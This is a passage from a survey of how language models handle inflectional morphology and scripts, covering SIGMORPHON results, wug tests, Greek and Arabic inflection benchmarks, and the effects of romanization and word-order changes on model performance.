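N and V stand for noun and verb, and SG and PL for singular and plural. ACC is the accusative, the case of the direct object, and ABL is the ablative ("from"). The answer to the Spanish item is a present subjunctive verb in the second person singular, in which the stem changes from *pon-* to *pong-*.

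The labels follow UniMorph, which is both a labelling scheme and a collection of inflection tables. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) reports that the scheme sorts more than 212 features into 23 dimensions. Gender is one dimension, with features such as MASC and FEM. UniMorph 4.0 covers 182 languages.

The usual metric is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the correct form. It is stricter for words with many affixes. A system that gets each affix right 97% of the time, independently of the others, will get 97% of one-affix words right but only 89% (0.97⁴) of four-affix words.

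Edit distance gives partial credit by counting the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the output. *Ponas* is one edit away from *pongas*, and *evlardan* is two away from *evlerden*. But a small distance doesn't always mean a small mistake. A Turkish speaker would probably understand *evlardan*, but *evlerde*, which is only one edit from *evlerden*, means "in the houses" rather than "from the houses".

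### What each SIGMORPHON task added

Most of the data comes from contests run by SIGMORPHON, a group of researchers in computational morphology and phonology. The organizers release training data, then score each team's system on hidden test items.

The first contest, in 2016, covered 10 languages. The 2017 contest covered 52, with training sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Varying the amount of data within one language separates the effect of resource level from that of language structure, which is rarely possible with published benchmark scores. In 2018 the main task grew to 103 languages, and the organizers added inflection in context, where a system is given a sentence such as "The ___ are barking" and the lemma *dog*, and must work out the features itself.

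The 2019 contest tested transfer between languages by pairing each language that had little training data with one that had more. *The SIGMORPHON 2019 Shared Task* (2019) notes that the design allowed only one partner language, although several languages may have overlapping words or affixes. The contest's winning system scored below the baseline in Uralic and Turkic languages.

The 2020 shared task was designed to test whether systems were biased towards familiar kinds of morphology (Vylomova, White and colleagues, 2020, *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*). The organizers reasoned that a system designed around Indo-European languages might favour suffixes and struggle with prefixes or with infixes, which go inside a word. Teams first had about two months to develop systems for 45 languages from five families. About a week before the final test, they received training data for 45 more languages,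 roughly half of them from ten new families. The organizers then tested the systems on all 90 languages together.

The late families were not harder. In a regression that accounted for the amount of training data, their languages had higher accuracy than the others when data was scarce. But this was a mild test of suffixing bias, because 11 of the 21 languages in the late families were Turkic or Dravidian, both of which rely on suffixes. Teams could also train on the new languages before the test. Two of the four systems that beat the best baseline used a separate model for each language, so those two systems had little opportunity to carry a bias from one language to another.

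### Accuracy by family in 2020

Vylomova and colleagues report these results, averaged over the submitted systems:

| Family | Languages | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger-Congo | 10 | 96.4 | 62.8–100 |
| Turkic | 9 | 93 | 51.5–100 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 3 | 91.7 | 41.1–99.0 |
| Siouan (Dakota) | 1 | 89.4 | 0–95.7 |
| Songhay (Zarma) | 1 | 88.6 | 0–100 |
| Indo-European | 29 | 86.9 | 0.02–100 |
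| Dravidian | 2 | 82.2 | 44.6–96.0 |
| Sino-Tibetan (Tibetan) | 1 | 82.1 | 67.9–85.1 |
| Uralic | 16 | 81.5 | 0–99.8 |
| Austronesian | 5 | 80.5 | 39.5–100 |
| Oto-Manguean | 10 | 78.5 | 18.7–99.1 |
| Uto-Aztecan (O'odham) | 1 | 76.4 | 54.8–82.5 |
| Southern Daly (Murrinh-Patha) | 1 | 73.2 | 21.2–91.9 |
| Algic (Cree) | 1 | 65.1 | 41.5–73 |
| Tungusic (Evenki) | 1 | 53.8 | 43.5–59.0 |

The average is about 85.5 when each language counts equally and 81.3 when each family counts equally. The family average is lower because the four hardest families have one language each. The best system scored higher than both averages, with 91.2 over all languages.

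Agglutinative morphology was not a general obstacle. Accuracy was above 98% in most Turkic languages, and the exceptions, Azerbaijani and Turkmen, had errors in their answer files. Mean accuracy was much lower for the Uralic languages, but it varied widely among them. At least one of the organizers' baselines got 99.9% of the Finnish items right, while Ludic, a small language related to Finnish, was among the hardest in the contest. Ludic had fewer than 400 training examples, and its data mixed dialects.

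Prefixes were not an obstacle either, since the predominantly prefixing Niger-Congo languages have the highest mean. This gives further reason to doubt that prefixes explain Swahili's low XNLI scores, although a contest system that only inflects words differs greatly from a model that interprets sentences. The Niger-Congo mean may also be inflated, because most of these languages had little data and Vylomova and colleagues suspect that the sources favoured regular forms.

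Poor data explains much of the low accuracy in Evenki, a language of Siberia and northern China. The examples came from recordings of speech in several dialects, transcribed with little standardization. Nouns ending in *-n* can form the plural with *-r* or *-l*, depending on the dialect, and the annotators labeled several past tenses all as PST. The item doesn't show which form the answer file contains, and some of the "wrong" answers may be possible forms. All systems scored between 43.5 and 59.0, which also suggests that the data limited accuracy.

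The results for Cree and Murrinh-Patha are harder to explain away. The Cree data had very large inflection tables but only 42 verbs, and systems often chose the wrong auxiliary before the verb. One auxiliary, *kitta*, can mark the future, the imperfective or the imperative. But rules could generate most of the forms, so the systems missed regularities that a linguist could write down. Murrinh-Patha, an Australian language, adds both prefixes and suffixes to its verb roots and has 39 conjugation classes. The mean score across systems was 73.2, but one system reached 91.9, so the patterns are at least partly learnable.

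One team wrote grammars by hand for 25 languages. The grammars did better than neural systems in some languages with very little data, such as Ingrian and Tagalog, but took a lot of work to write.

### Words that appear in both training and test data

The high scores of 2020 have another weakness. The organizers assigned word forms to the training and test sets at random, so a system could train on *evler* "houses" and then be tested on *evlerden*. The stem was already in its training data, and it only had to add the suffixes.

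Systems averaged above 0.9 accuracy on morphological inflection, and many researchers considered the task mostly solved. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2022) re-split the data by lemma, so that no word had forms in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell by as much as 95 points in languages with little data and by about 10 points on average in those with a lot.

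*Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (Liu and Hulden, 2021) had reported a similar drop. In six of the Niger-Congo languages from the 2020 contest, every test lemma also appeared in the training data. When Liu and Hulden divided the data so that training and test shared no lemmas, a Transformer, the type of network behind most of the best contest systems, did far worse, although inflection in these languages is very regular. The high mean for Niger-Congo therefore partly reflects how the organizers divided the data.

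The systems mainly had trouble copying unfamiliar stems. Liu and Hulden added the dictionary forms of the test words to the training data, with a label that meant "copy this word". Accuracy rose dramatically, although the system had still seen no inflected forms of those words. Training on made-up stems, assembled from two- to four-letter pieces of real words, also helped a lot. Neither change introduced new endings, so a low score on unseen words may show that a system copies strings poorly, even if it has learned the morphology.

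Accuracy seems to depend on the number of different words in the training data as well as on overlap. Liu and Hulden tested Finnish, where only 3% of the test lemmas in the original contest data also appeared in the training data. Their replacement training set removed even that overlap and had 7,136 examples instead of 1,000, yet accuracy fell sharply. The likely reason is that the new examples came from only 100 different words, while the original ones came from 985.

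Payne and Kodner support this reading in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*. They found an average drop of only 11% from seen to unseen lemmas, and that the number of different lemmas in training affects results on unseen words much more than on seen ones. Earlier estimates of the drop ranged from 0% to 30%, so its size depends heavily on how researchers construct the data.

Features can overlap as well as lemmas. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) recommends reporting accuracy separately for each combination, because random sampling fills test sets with the easier kinds. Suppose the training data contains *evlerden* (*ev*, ABL;PL) but no dative singular and no form of *okul* "school". Two of the four kinds of item then look like this:

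| Test item | Lemma seen | Feature set seen | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *okul*, N;ABL;PL | no | yes | *okullardan* |
| *ev*, N;DAT;SG | yes | no | *eve* |

In the other two, either both parts were seen or neither was. Unseen feature sets are likely to pose a different challenge in each morphological type. A system that has learned the Turkish plural and ablative suffixes from separate words can combine them. The Russian plural instrumental ending *-ami* can't be built from separate plural and instrumental endings, so a system trained without it has little basis for predicting it.

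Later contests adopted stricter splits. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0* (2022) covered 33 languages from 11 families and included tests on unseen lemmas. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023) covered 26 languages from nine families and split the data by lemma for all of them. Scores from these contests cannot be compared with those from 2020 because both the languages and the splits changed.

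### Wug tests of language models

The SIGMORPHON contests were for systems that learn to inflect one or more languages from labelled examples. They were not designed to test large language models, as Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *YallaMorph*. A general language model usually gets only a prompt, so it may be able to produce the right word form but still fail because it misinterprets a label like "N;ABL;PL". The answers may also have been in its training data, because the UniMorph tables are public.

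A wug test avoids both problems. The psychologist Jean Berko introduced it in 1958 to find out whether children know grammatical rules or just remember words. Berko showed children a picture of a creature and said, "This is a wug." A second picture showed two of them, and the children had to complete "Now there are two ___." A child who answers "wugs" can't have memorized the plural, because Berko invented the word.

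The same reasoning applies to a language model, provided that the word is new. *Wug* is no longer suitable because it appears in many texts about linguistics. A model can also inflect an invented word by analogy with a real one. If it has learned *buckets*, it can form *bockets* by changing a letter, without any general rule for plurals. Analogy is a legitimate way to generalize, and people use it too, but it makes invented words that closely resemble real ones an easier test.

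Dictionaries don't list invented words, so researchers often use speakers' answers as the standard. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) does this for Spanish verbs such as *poner*. It compares models with 107 native speakers who, in an earlier experiment, saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and supplied a third. The models in the 2026 study, small networks trained only to inflect, learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as the speakers did.

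### Speakers or grammatical complexity

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a plural wug test to six models and to 40 native speakers of each of four languages. They invented 30 words for each language, such as *bocket* and *mucumber* in English, by changing the first consonant of real words. They measured complexity as the average of two scores calculated from Grambank, one for how much a language uses affixes and one for how many distinctions its grammar requires.

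| Language | Speakers | Complexity | Human accuracy | Rank by model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Spanish | about 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| Greek | about 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | about 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also did so in English. BERT failed almost completely in every language, probably because it fills gaps with entries from a fixed vocabulary, which would not include the plural of an invented word. Excluding BERT, the models did about as well as people overall and significantly better in English. Some of the human errors in English were typing mistakes or real words, such as *computer* for *fomputer*. Others were plurals like *sungi* for *sungus*, which the researchers counted as wrong even though *sungi* follows the pattern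 of *fungi*.

Pantelidou and colleagues then fitted two regressions to predict accuracy, one from the number of speakers and one from complexity. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better, with an Akaike information criterion (a measure of fit on which lower is better) of 277.9, compared with 290.7 for complexity. They use the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training data, and conclude that data matters more than grammar.

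Four languages can't support this conclusion. Predicted accuracy from highest to lowest should be English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan if it rises with the number of speakers, and English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek if it falls with complexity. The two rankings differ only in whether Greek or Catalan comes last, and the difference between those two languages was not statistically significant. Catalan may also have come last because of its spelling. Models and people often wrote *fronjes* instead of *fronges* as the plural of the invented word *fronja*, which breaks a spelling rule but not a rule of plural formation.

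The best-fitting regression in the study uses the number of speakers, complexity and an interaction between the two. It predicts that, of two languages with similar numbers of speakers, the more complex one will do better. But the regression has four coefficients, including the constant term, and covers only four languages, so it could reproduce almost any set of four averages.

Pantelidou and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and contains no agglutinative language. They also note that their complexity scores cover much more than plurals, and that speaker numbers are a rough guide to how much data is available for a language. Basque has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili about 150 million, but Basque has six times as many Wikipedia articles.

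Pantelidou and colleagues summarize earlier wug tests of ChatGPT, which add to the disagreement. In 2023 Weissweiler and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. It never matched the best human annotator or the strongest specialized system, and it did best in German. English has more text and simpler plurals than German, so neither the amount of data nor the simplicity of the plurals predicts that result. The model also sometimes replaced an invented word with a common real one.

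In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in French, German, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Both models usually produced the expected forms, and accuracy varied with how predictable a language's forms are. All three studies cover four to six languages, and they use different test items and models. Their conclusions about data and complexity conflict, as we would expect from samples of this size.

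### Rare words in Greek

Tests can also limit memorization by using real but rare words. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 items on Greek nouns, verbs and adjectives, mostly using words that occur fewer than ten times per million words of film subtitles. Each item has a recognition version and a production version. In recognition, the model chooses among four forms of the word, so random guessing would score about 25%. In production, it writes the form or, in half the items, a whole set of forms, such as a verb in all six persons.

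| Model | Recognition | Production, per form | Production, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 (27B) | 91.2 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8 | 72.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0 | 68.5 | 52.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 83.6 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| Krikri-8B (built for Greek) | 81.6 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Meltemi-7B (built for Greek) | 76.8 | 9.4 | 13.6 |

The last column counts an item only if every form in it is correct, including the position of the accent, which distinguishes words such as *nómos* "law" and *nomós* "prefecture".

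Recognition scores are a poor guide to which model can write Greek. EuroLLM recognizes more forms than Gemma but produces far fewer. The Gemma score also contrasts with the MultiBLiMP results, where an older and slightly smaller Gemma model got almost all Greek agreement pairs right.

Some of the production errors may have little to do with morphology, since the prompt also requires models to give the bare forms one per line and in a fixed order. Meltemi, which has by far the lowest production score, follows only 35% of the prompts in an English instruction-following test, compared with more than 70% for every other model in the study. Weak instruction following can't explain Krikri's result, since Krikri scores 81% on the same test. Perros and colleagues suspect that the Greek models rely on memorized forms.

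The best model's result calls for some caution because Perros and colleagues built both the model and the test. They trained Qwen3.6-27B further on undisclosed data, which raised its per-item production score from 63.0 to 84.0. They kept the test words out of the training material on inflection, so the gain does not come from simply memorizing the answers. It suggests that developers can improve inflection considerably without a larger model. Only one linguist checked the items, and all models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped some of them.

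### Rare and impossible forms in Arabic

Reda and colleagues built a much larger test for Arabic, with 663,804 items. Arabic changes the vowels inside a word and also attaches pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions to it, so "her committee" is a single word. The prompt gives the lemma, an English translation and the grammatical features, and the model must produce the inflected form.

With ten worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 51.9% of the forms right, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 49.7%. Fanar, the best of the models developed for Arabic, got 21.5%. A form counted as right only if it included all the vowel marks, which Arabic writers usually leave out. Without the marks, GPT-5.4 reached 67.0%.

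Reda and colleagues also sorted the items by how often the correct form occurs in a large collection of Arabic text. A selection of the results for GPT-5.4 shows the pattern:

| Occurrences of the correct form | Share of items | Accuracy with vowel marks | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.8% | 79.4 | 88.1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 5.4% | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| 1 to 10 | 8.4% | 65.5 | 81.6 |
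| None | 59.8% | 52.3 | 71.1 |
| No such form exists | 12.9% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Reda and colleagues take the decline as a sign that GPT-5.4 relies heavily on memorization. But the model still writes 71% of the unattested forms correctly if vowels are ignored, which would be hard to do by memory alone. Rare forms also tend to combine more features and attached words, so they may be harder for reasons other than frequency. Lemma frequency made little difference, with scores of 59.2% for common words and 55.1% for rare ones without attached words.

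The items in the last row of the table ask for forms that don't exist. For example, *maktab* "office" is masculine and has no feminine. Adding the feminine ending gives *maktaba*, which is a real word but means "library". The correct response is to say that there is no such form, which GPT-5.4 seldom did. Leaving these items out raises its overall accuracy from 51.9% to about 58%, or from 67% to 75% without vowel marks. They measure whether a model will reject a faulty request, which is useful but different from knowing how to inflect a word.

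The test also depends on a database of Arabic morphology. A program generated the correct answers from this database, which also determines which nouns are treated as having no feminine form. Any gap in the database lowers the models' scores, as the mixed dialects did for Evenki. Reda and colleagues warn that exact-match scoring may reject some acceptable spellings.

The Greek and Arabic tests cannot show whether one type of morphology is harder than another, because each covers only one language and they differ in items, prompts and scoring. A comparison would need matched items in several languages of each type, with similar word frequencies and the same models.

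### Word forms in questions and answers

An inflection item tests a word's form and almost nothing about its meaning. A model could inflect *ev* perfectly without knowing that it means "house" or when a speaker would use the ablative. Hlavnova and Ruder test the two together with M2C, a tool that generates short reading questions in 12 languages.

M2C fills templates with words and uses UniMorph features to make them agree. For French, the template "{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}" takes the adjective's gender from the name, so it produces *Julien est grand* "Julien is tall" but *Juliette est grande*. Hlavnova and Ruder entered the inflected forms for their experiments by hand because automatic inflection was too unreliable. The tool they considered was over 90% accurate in many languages but only 23% accurate in Arabic.

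They generated 2,000 questions from each template and tested five models from Google, all from 2023 or earlier. The strongest, PaLM 2, averaged 98.1% in English and 92.8% over all languages, with the lowest average in Swahili, at 83.9%. These averages cover negation, numbers, location, time and comparison. Four further tests each deal with a feature of one language:

| Test | mT5-XXL | PaLM-L | PaLM 2 |
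|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish possessive suffixes | 1.2 | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Russian verbs of motion | 62.6 | 90 | 99.4 |
| Chinese measure words | 38.8 | 71.6 | 77.5 |
| Swahili clock times | 0 | 13.6 | 69 |

The Finnish test involves words such as *siskollani* "my sister has", which adds two suffixes to *sisko* "sister". PaLM 2 handled these almost perfectly. It had more trouble in Chinese, which has little inflection but requires different measure words for books, pairs and vehicles. The Swahili test requires knowledge of how speakers tell time, rather than of word forms. Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise, so 11:30 in the morning is 5:30.

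In Finnish, PaLM 2 averages 88.7% on the ten general tests, almost ten points below English. Nearly all of the gap comes from one test, on which it scored 0. On the other nine it averages 98.5%, compared with 98.9% in English, which suggests that Finnish's complicated morphology is not the general cause. In the failed test, the model reads that someone would buy one item if it were smaller and another if it were cheaper, and must identify which one the person would buy if it were not so big. PaLM 2 also did badly on this test in Slovak (18.1%) and Russian (44.2%), but scored 90.6% in English.

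Hlavnova and Ruder examined how often morphology caused the errors of PaLM-L, a somewhat weaker model, in Finnish, Slovak and Russian. In one Slovak negation test, about half the wrong answers had a faulty suffix or accent. In Finnish and Russian the share was below 15% on most tests, so the model usually gave the wrong answer rather than the right answer in the wrong form.

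## Experiments that change script or word order in the test text

Most of the comparisons so far set one language against another, so a gap between scripts or word orders could also come from training data or vocabulary. Researchers can reduce this problem by altering the test itself. They take a text in one language, change its script or the order of its words, and give the model both versions. The effect of the change is the difference between two scores of the same model:

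effect = score on the original text − score on the altered text

The two versions of the test text have the same language and content, but the model has not been trained equally on both. For example, its training data may include billions of Hindi words in the Devanagari script and far fewer in Latin letters. These experiments therefore show how well a trained model handles a written form, not how hard that form would be to learn from equal amounts of text.

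Most of the script experiments use romanization, rewriting a text in Latin letters. Hindi घर "house" becomes *ghar*. If Latin script itself made a language easier for models, they should do better on the romanized version. Many people also type this way. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nepali health chatbot whose users wrote 61% of their queries in romanized Nepali and only 23% in Devanagari.

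### Health messages in two scripts

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) used WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to a maternal health organization in India. The sample has 1,058 messages in native scripts, 1,774 romanized ones and 321 in English. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell.

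The main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of messages given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of messages deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Khullar and colleagues averaged the F1 of the three labels, weighted by how common each label is. Every model had its lowest score on the romanized messages. Even Sarvam-M, which its developers built for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points. For two of the models, the paper gives scores by language:

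| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanized | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| All messages together | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |
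| Language average | 79.6 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 66.9 |

GPT-4o's score over all messages is 2.6 points lower on romanized text than on native script. This drop is smaller than the drop in any single language because the two sets of messages contain different mixtures of languages. Hindi, one of the easier languages here, makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. Marathi, the hardest, makes up 9% of the romanized set and 24% of the native-script set. When every language counts equally, the drop is 5.8 points for GPT-4o and about 12 for Qwen3-80B, so the pooled scores understate GPT-4o's loss by about half and Qwen's by more than a third.

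Missed emergencies made up only a minority of the additional errors. Averaged over four of the best models, the share of emergencies the models recognized barely changed, from 66.8% in native script to 65.4% in romanized text, but the share of non-emergencies they called too vague to judge rose from 12.8% to 25.2%. One such message asks in romanized Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described it as a general inquiry but still labelled it "too vague", although it had correctly labelled a similar question in native-script Marathi.

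### The same prompts in both scripts

Different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages, and those who type in Latin letters may write shorter or less clear messages, which would be harder to label in any script. Khullar and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 453 prompts that physicians had sorted by urgency, taken from OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench. GPT-4o translated every prompt into the six languages, once in native script and once in Latin letters. All five models tested did worse on the romanized version, losing 5.4 points on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only about 3.

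This comparison assumes that GPT-4o writes both versions equally well. If its romanized Kannada has more mistakes than its native-script Kannada, or uses spellings that no Kannada speaker would choose, the tested models lose points for GPT-4o's errors.

Khullar and colleagues also did the reverse, using GPT-4o to convert the real romanized messages into native script. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. The messages are the same before and after conversion, so unclear content can't explain the gain. Weighting the native-script scores from the table by the mix of languages in the romanized messages gives about 81 for GPT-4o and 80 for Qwen3-80B, so conversion recovers roughly four fifths of the loss in both models.

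However, when Khullar and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to convert every romanized message and then reason step by step, it recognized only 51.7% of the emergencies, compared with 64.3% when it labelled the messages directly. When they applied this procedure only to messages that the model had first classified as too vague, recognition rose to 69.3% and the F1 score to 82.5.

These results are strong evidence that a non-Latin script is not a disadvantage in itself. The models did better on Hindi in Devanagari than in the Latin alphabet, presumably because most of the Hindi in their training data is in Devanagari and has consistent spelling. Performance depends on how familiar the written form is. The agreement tests are consistent with this, since Gemma did about as well in Hindi, Greek and Russian as in English. A benchmark with only native-script text will overestimate how well a model serves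 people who type in Latin letters, who wrote about four fifths of the Hindi messages in this sample.

It is less clear whether romanization mainly prevents models from understanding a message or from acting on it. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and judge whether it had understood each HealthBench prompt. Qwen3-32B had adequately understood the prompt for 92% of its wrong labels in romanized Hindi, but for only 31% in romanized Telugu. When they kept only the prompts that the model had understood in both scripts, F1 was still lower in Latin letters (70.9) than in native script (74.8). The change in F1 with romanization ranged from a loss of 11 points in Kannada to a gain of about 1 in Punjabi. This separation of understanding from action is approximate, because GPT-5.1 agreed with human judges in 86% of the cases they checked and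 written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reaches an answer.

### What romanization removes

Romanization can also delete information. Nepali पनि "also" and पानी "water" differ in vowel length, but both become *pani* in Pant and colleagues' scheme. In a sample of ordinary Nepali, 13.8% of all the words have a romanized spelling that also stands for at least one other Nepali spelling. A romanized test therefore differs slightly in content from the original, and some of the lost points may reflect real ambiguity.

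The choice of spelling also affects scores. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on translating sentences from Bangla dialects into English. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.2 to 8.9 chrF++ points lower on romanized text across three romanization schemes. All three schemes use Latin letters, so the variation must come from how familiar or ambiguous each scheme's spellings are.

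Jawad and colleagues also converted the romanized text back into Bangla script with fixed rules. This did not help, and 14% to 21% of the characters came out wrong. They conclude that romanization irreversibly destroys information. In *Script Gap*, conversion with GPT-4o recovered most of the loss, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong, at least for the languages in that study. Unlike a fixed rule, GPT-4o can use context. For example, in a sentence about thirst, *pani* almost certainly means "water".

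The Bangla study should carry less weight than *Script Gap*. Some of its figures are suspiciously regular. When the prompt contains worked examples, romanization lowers the F1 of all seven models on a classification task by exactly 2.0 points. After additional training, it lowers the translation scores of all four open models by exactly 12.0 points on BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. Independent measurements would rarely agree so closely. The study's claim that romanized text is consistently worse also conflicts with its own table, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gets a BLEU score of 32.5 on romanized text and 25.4 on native script when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. That prompt includes a transliteration step, which may have raised the romanized score.

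### When Latin letters help

Romanization can still be useful for a model that has learned mostly English. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *RomanSetu*, worked with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta whose tokenizer barely covers the scripts of India. Romanization greatly reduced its fertility:

| Language | Tokens per word, native script | Tokens per word, romanized |
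|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 18.44 | 3.39 |
| Malayalam | 12.85 | 5.04 |
| Tamil | 12.11 | 4.89 |
| Marathi | 8.91 | 3.64 |
| Hindi | 7.36 | 2.98 |

A Gujarati character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a tokenizer that splits a six-character word into single bytes produces 18 tokens, close to the average in the table.

The lower token count had little effect on translation by itself. Without further training, Llama 2 translated into English equally badly from both scripts, scoring 22.5 on chrF, a metric similar to chrF++. Husain and colleagues then trained one copy on native-script text and another on the same text in Latin letters, using about 500 million words per language. After a further round of training on instructions, the romanized copy scored 50.8 when translating into English and the native-script copy 49.8. The romanized copy had a much larger lead when translating out of English,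 scoring 46.9 against 37.4. But the native-script copy was better at recognizing positive and negative opinions, with an F1 of 88.9 against 82.4.

The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. *Script Gap* shows that existing models perform worse on text in an unfamiliar written form. *RomanSetu* shows that Latin letters can be the better choice for teaching a new language to a model with an unsuitable tokenizer. The benefit of using Latin letters is probably smaller for newer models whose tokenizers cover more scripts. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) notes that few researchers have applied transliteration to decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots.

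Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is also a poor way to choose among models. Pant and colleagues trained three small models on 9,000 examples of romanized Nepali. Gemma-2-2B had the worst results on every measure even though it produced the fewest tokens per word, 2.72. But it was the smallest of the three and was pretrained on the least text, so the comparison doesn't show that low fertility is harmful.

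### How models represent script internally

Some researchers look for the effect of script in a model's activations. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, and normally only the last layer produces a prediction. The logit lens applies the final prediction step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would predict at each one.

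When Llama 2 translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari form did. Saji and colleagues found such traces in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese, and suggest that models use Latin letters as a bridge between meaning and the native script. But the traces were infrequent. They appeared in at most about 1% of cases per layer for the first token of a word in most languages, and in up to about 20% for the last token. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model needs these traces to produce the right word.

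In another experiment, Saji and colleagues took the activations from a model reading one word, such as "elephant", and inserted them while it was translating a different word, such as "sun". If they did this from an early enough layer, the model produced the translation of "elephant" instead. The results were almost identical whether the inserted activations came from native-script or romanized text, so the model appears to represent a word's meaning similarly in both scripts.

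Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to find the opposite. They looked for units that are active mainly in one language. A unit here is either a single neuron or a feature that a second network extracts from the activations of many neurons. For each unit, they measured how often it is active in each language, scaled these numbers so that they add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

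H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_k ln p_k)

With four languages, a unit active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0, and a unit equally active in all four has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Units with low entropy count as associated with a language.

Verma and colleagues then repeated the search on altered text and compared the two sets of units:

overlap = number of units in both sets / number of units in at least one set

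If two sets of 100 units share 40, they contain 160 distinct units, so the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. The overlap between native-script and romanized text was usually below 0.3. Romanized text shared almost no units with English. When the researchers instead shuffled the words in each sentence, the overlap with the original text was often above 0.7 in languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean. It was lower for the extracted features in several Latin-script languages. The main experiments used models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the pattern also held in models with 8 and 9 billion.

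These findings are compatible with *RomanLens* because the search keeps only units that distinguish languages, which excludes any unit that responds to "elephant" in every language and script. A model can have separate units for recognizing Devanagari and romanized Hindi while using shared units for what the words mean. The larger models translated romanized text reasonably well despite low overlap, so low overlap doesn't imply failure. Low overlap shows that script strongly affects how a model recognizes a language, but it doesn't explain why the models in *Script Gap* mislabelled romanized messages.

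### Scrambled sentences in five languages

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, altered word order more systematically. They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and had mBERT and XLM-R restore it. The models saw each sentence in four orders. In a separate change, the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form. An invented English sentence, with *feeds* as the hidden word, shows what the changes do:

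| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original order | the farmer ___ the horses today |
| All words shuffled | today the ___ horses the farmer |
| Only content words shuffled | the horses today the ___ farmer |
| Heads swapped with dependents | farmer the the horses ___ today |
| Dictionary forms | the farmer ___ the horse today |

A head is the word that a phrase is built around, such as the verb of a clause, and its dependents are the words attached to it. The fourth version swaps each head with one of its dependents. In the last version, the correct answer changes too, from *feeds* to *feed*.

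Feldman and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of the original accuracy that a change removes:

S = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy

In English, mBERT restored 21.9% of the hidden words in normal sentences and 6.0% after the swaps, so S = (0.219 − 0.060) / 0.219 = 0.73. The table gives its results for all five languages:

| Language | Original accuracy | Loss, all words shuffled | Loss, content words shuffled | Loss, heads swapped | Words moved by the swaps | Loss, dictionary forms | Words changed by dictionary forms |
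|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 93% | 44% | 73% | 46% | 24% | 19% |
| German | 14.3% | 91% | 47% | 46% | 34% | 58% | 34% |
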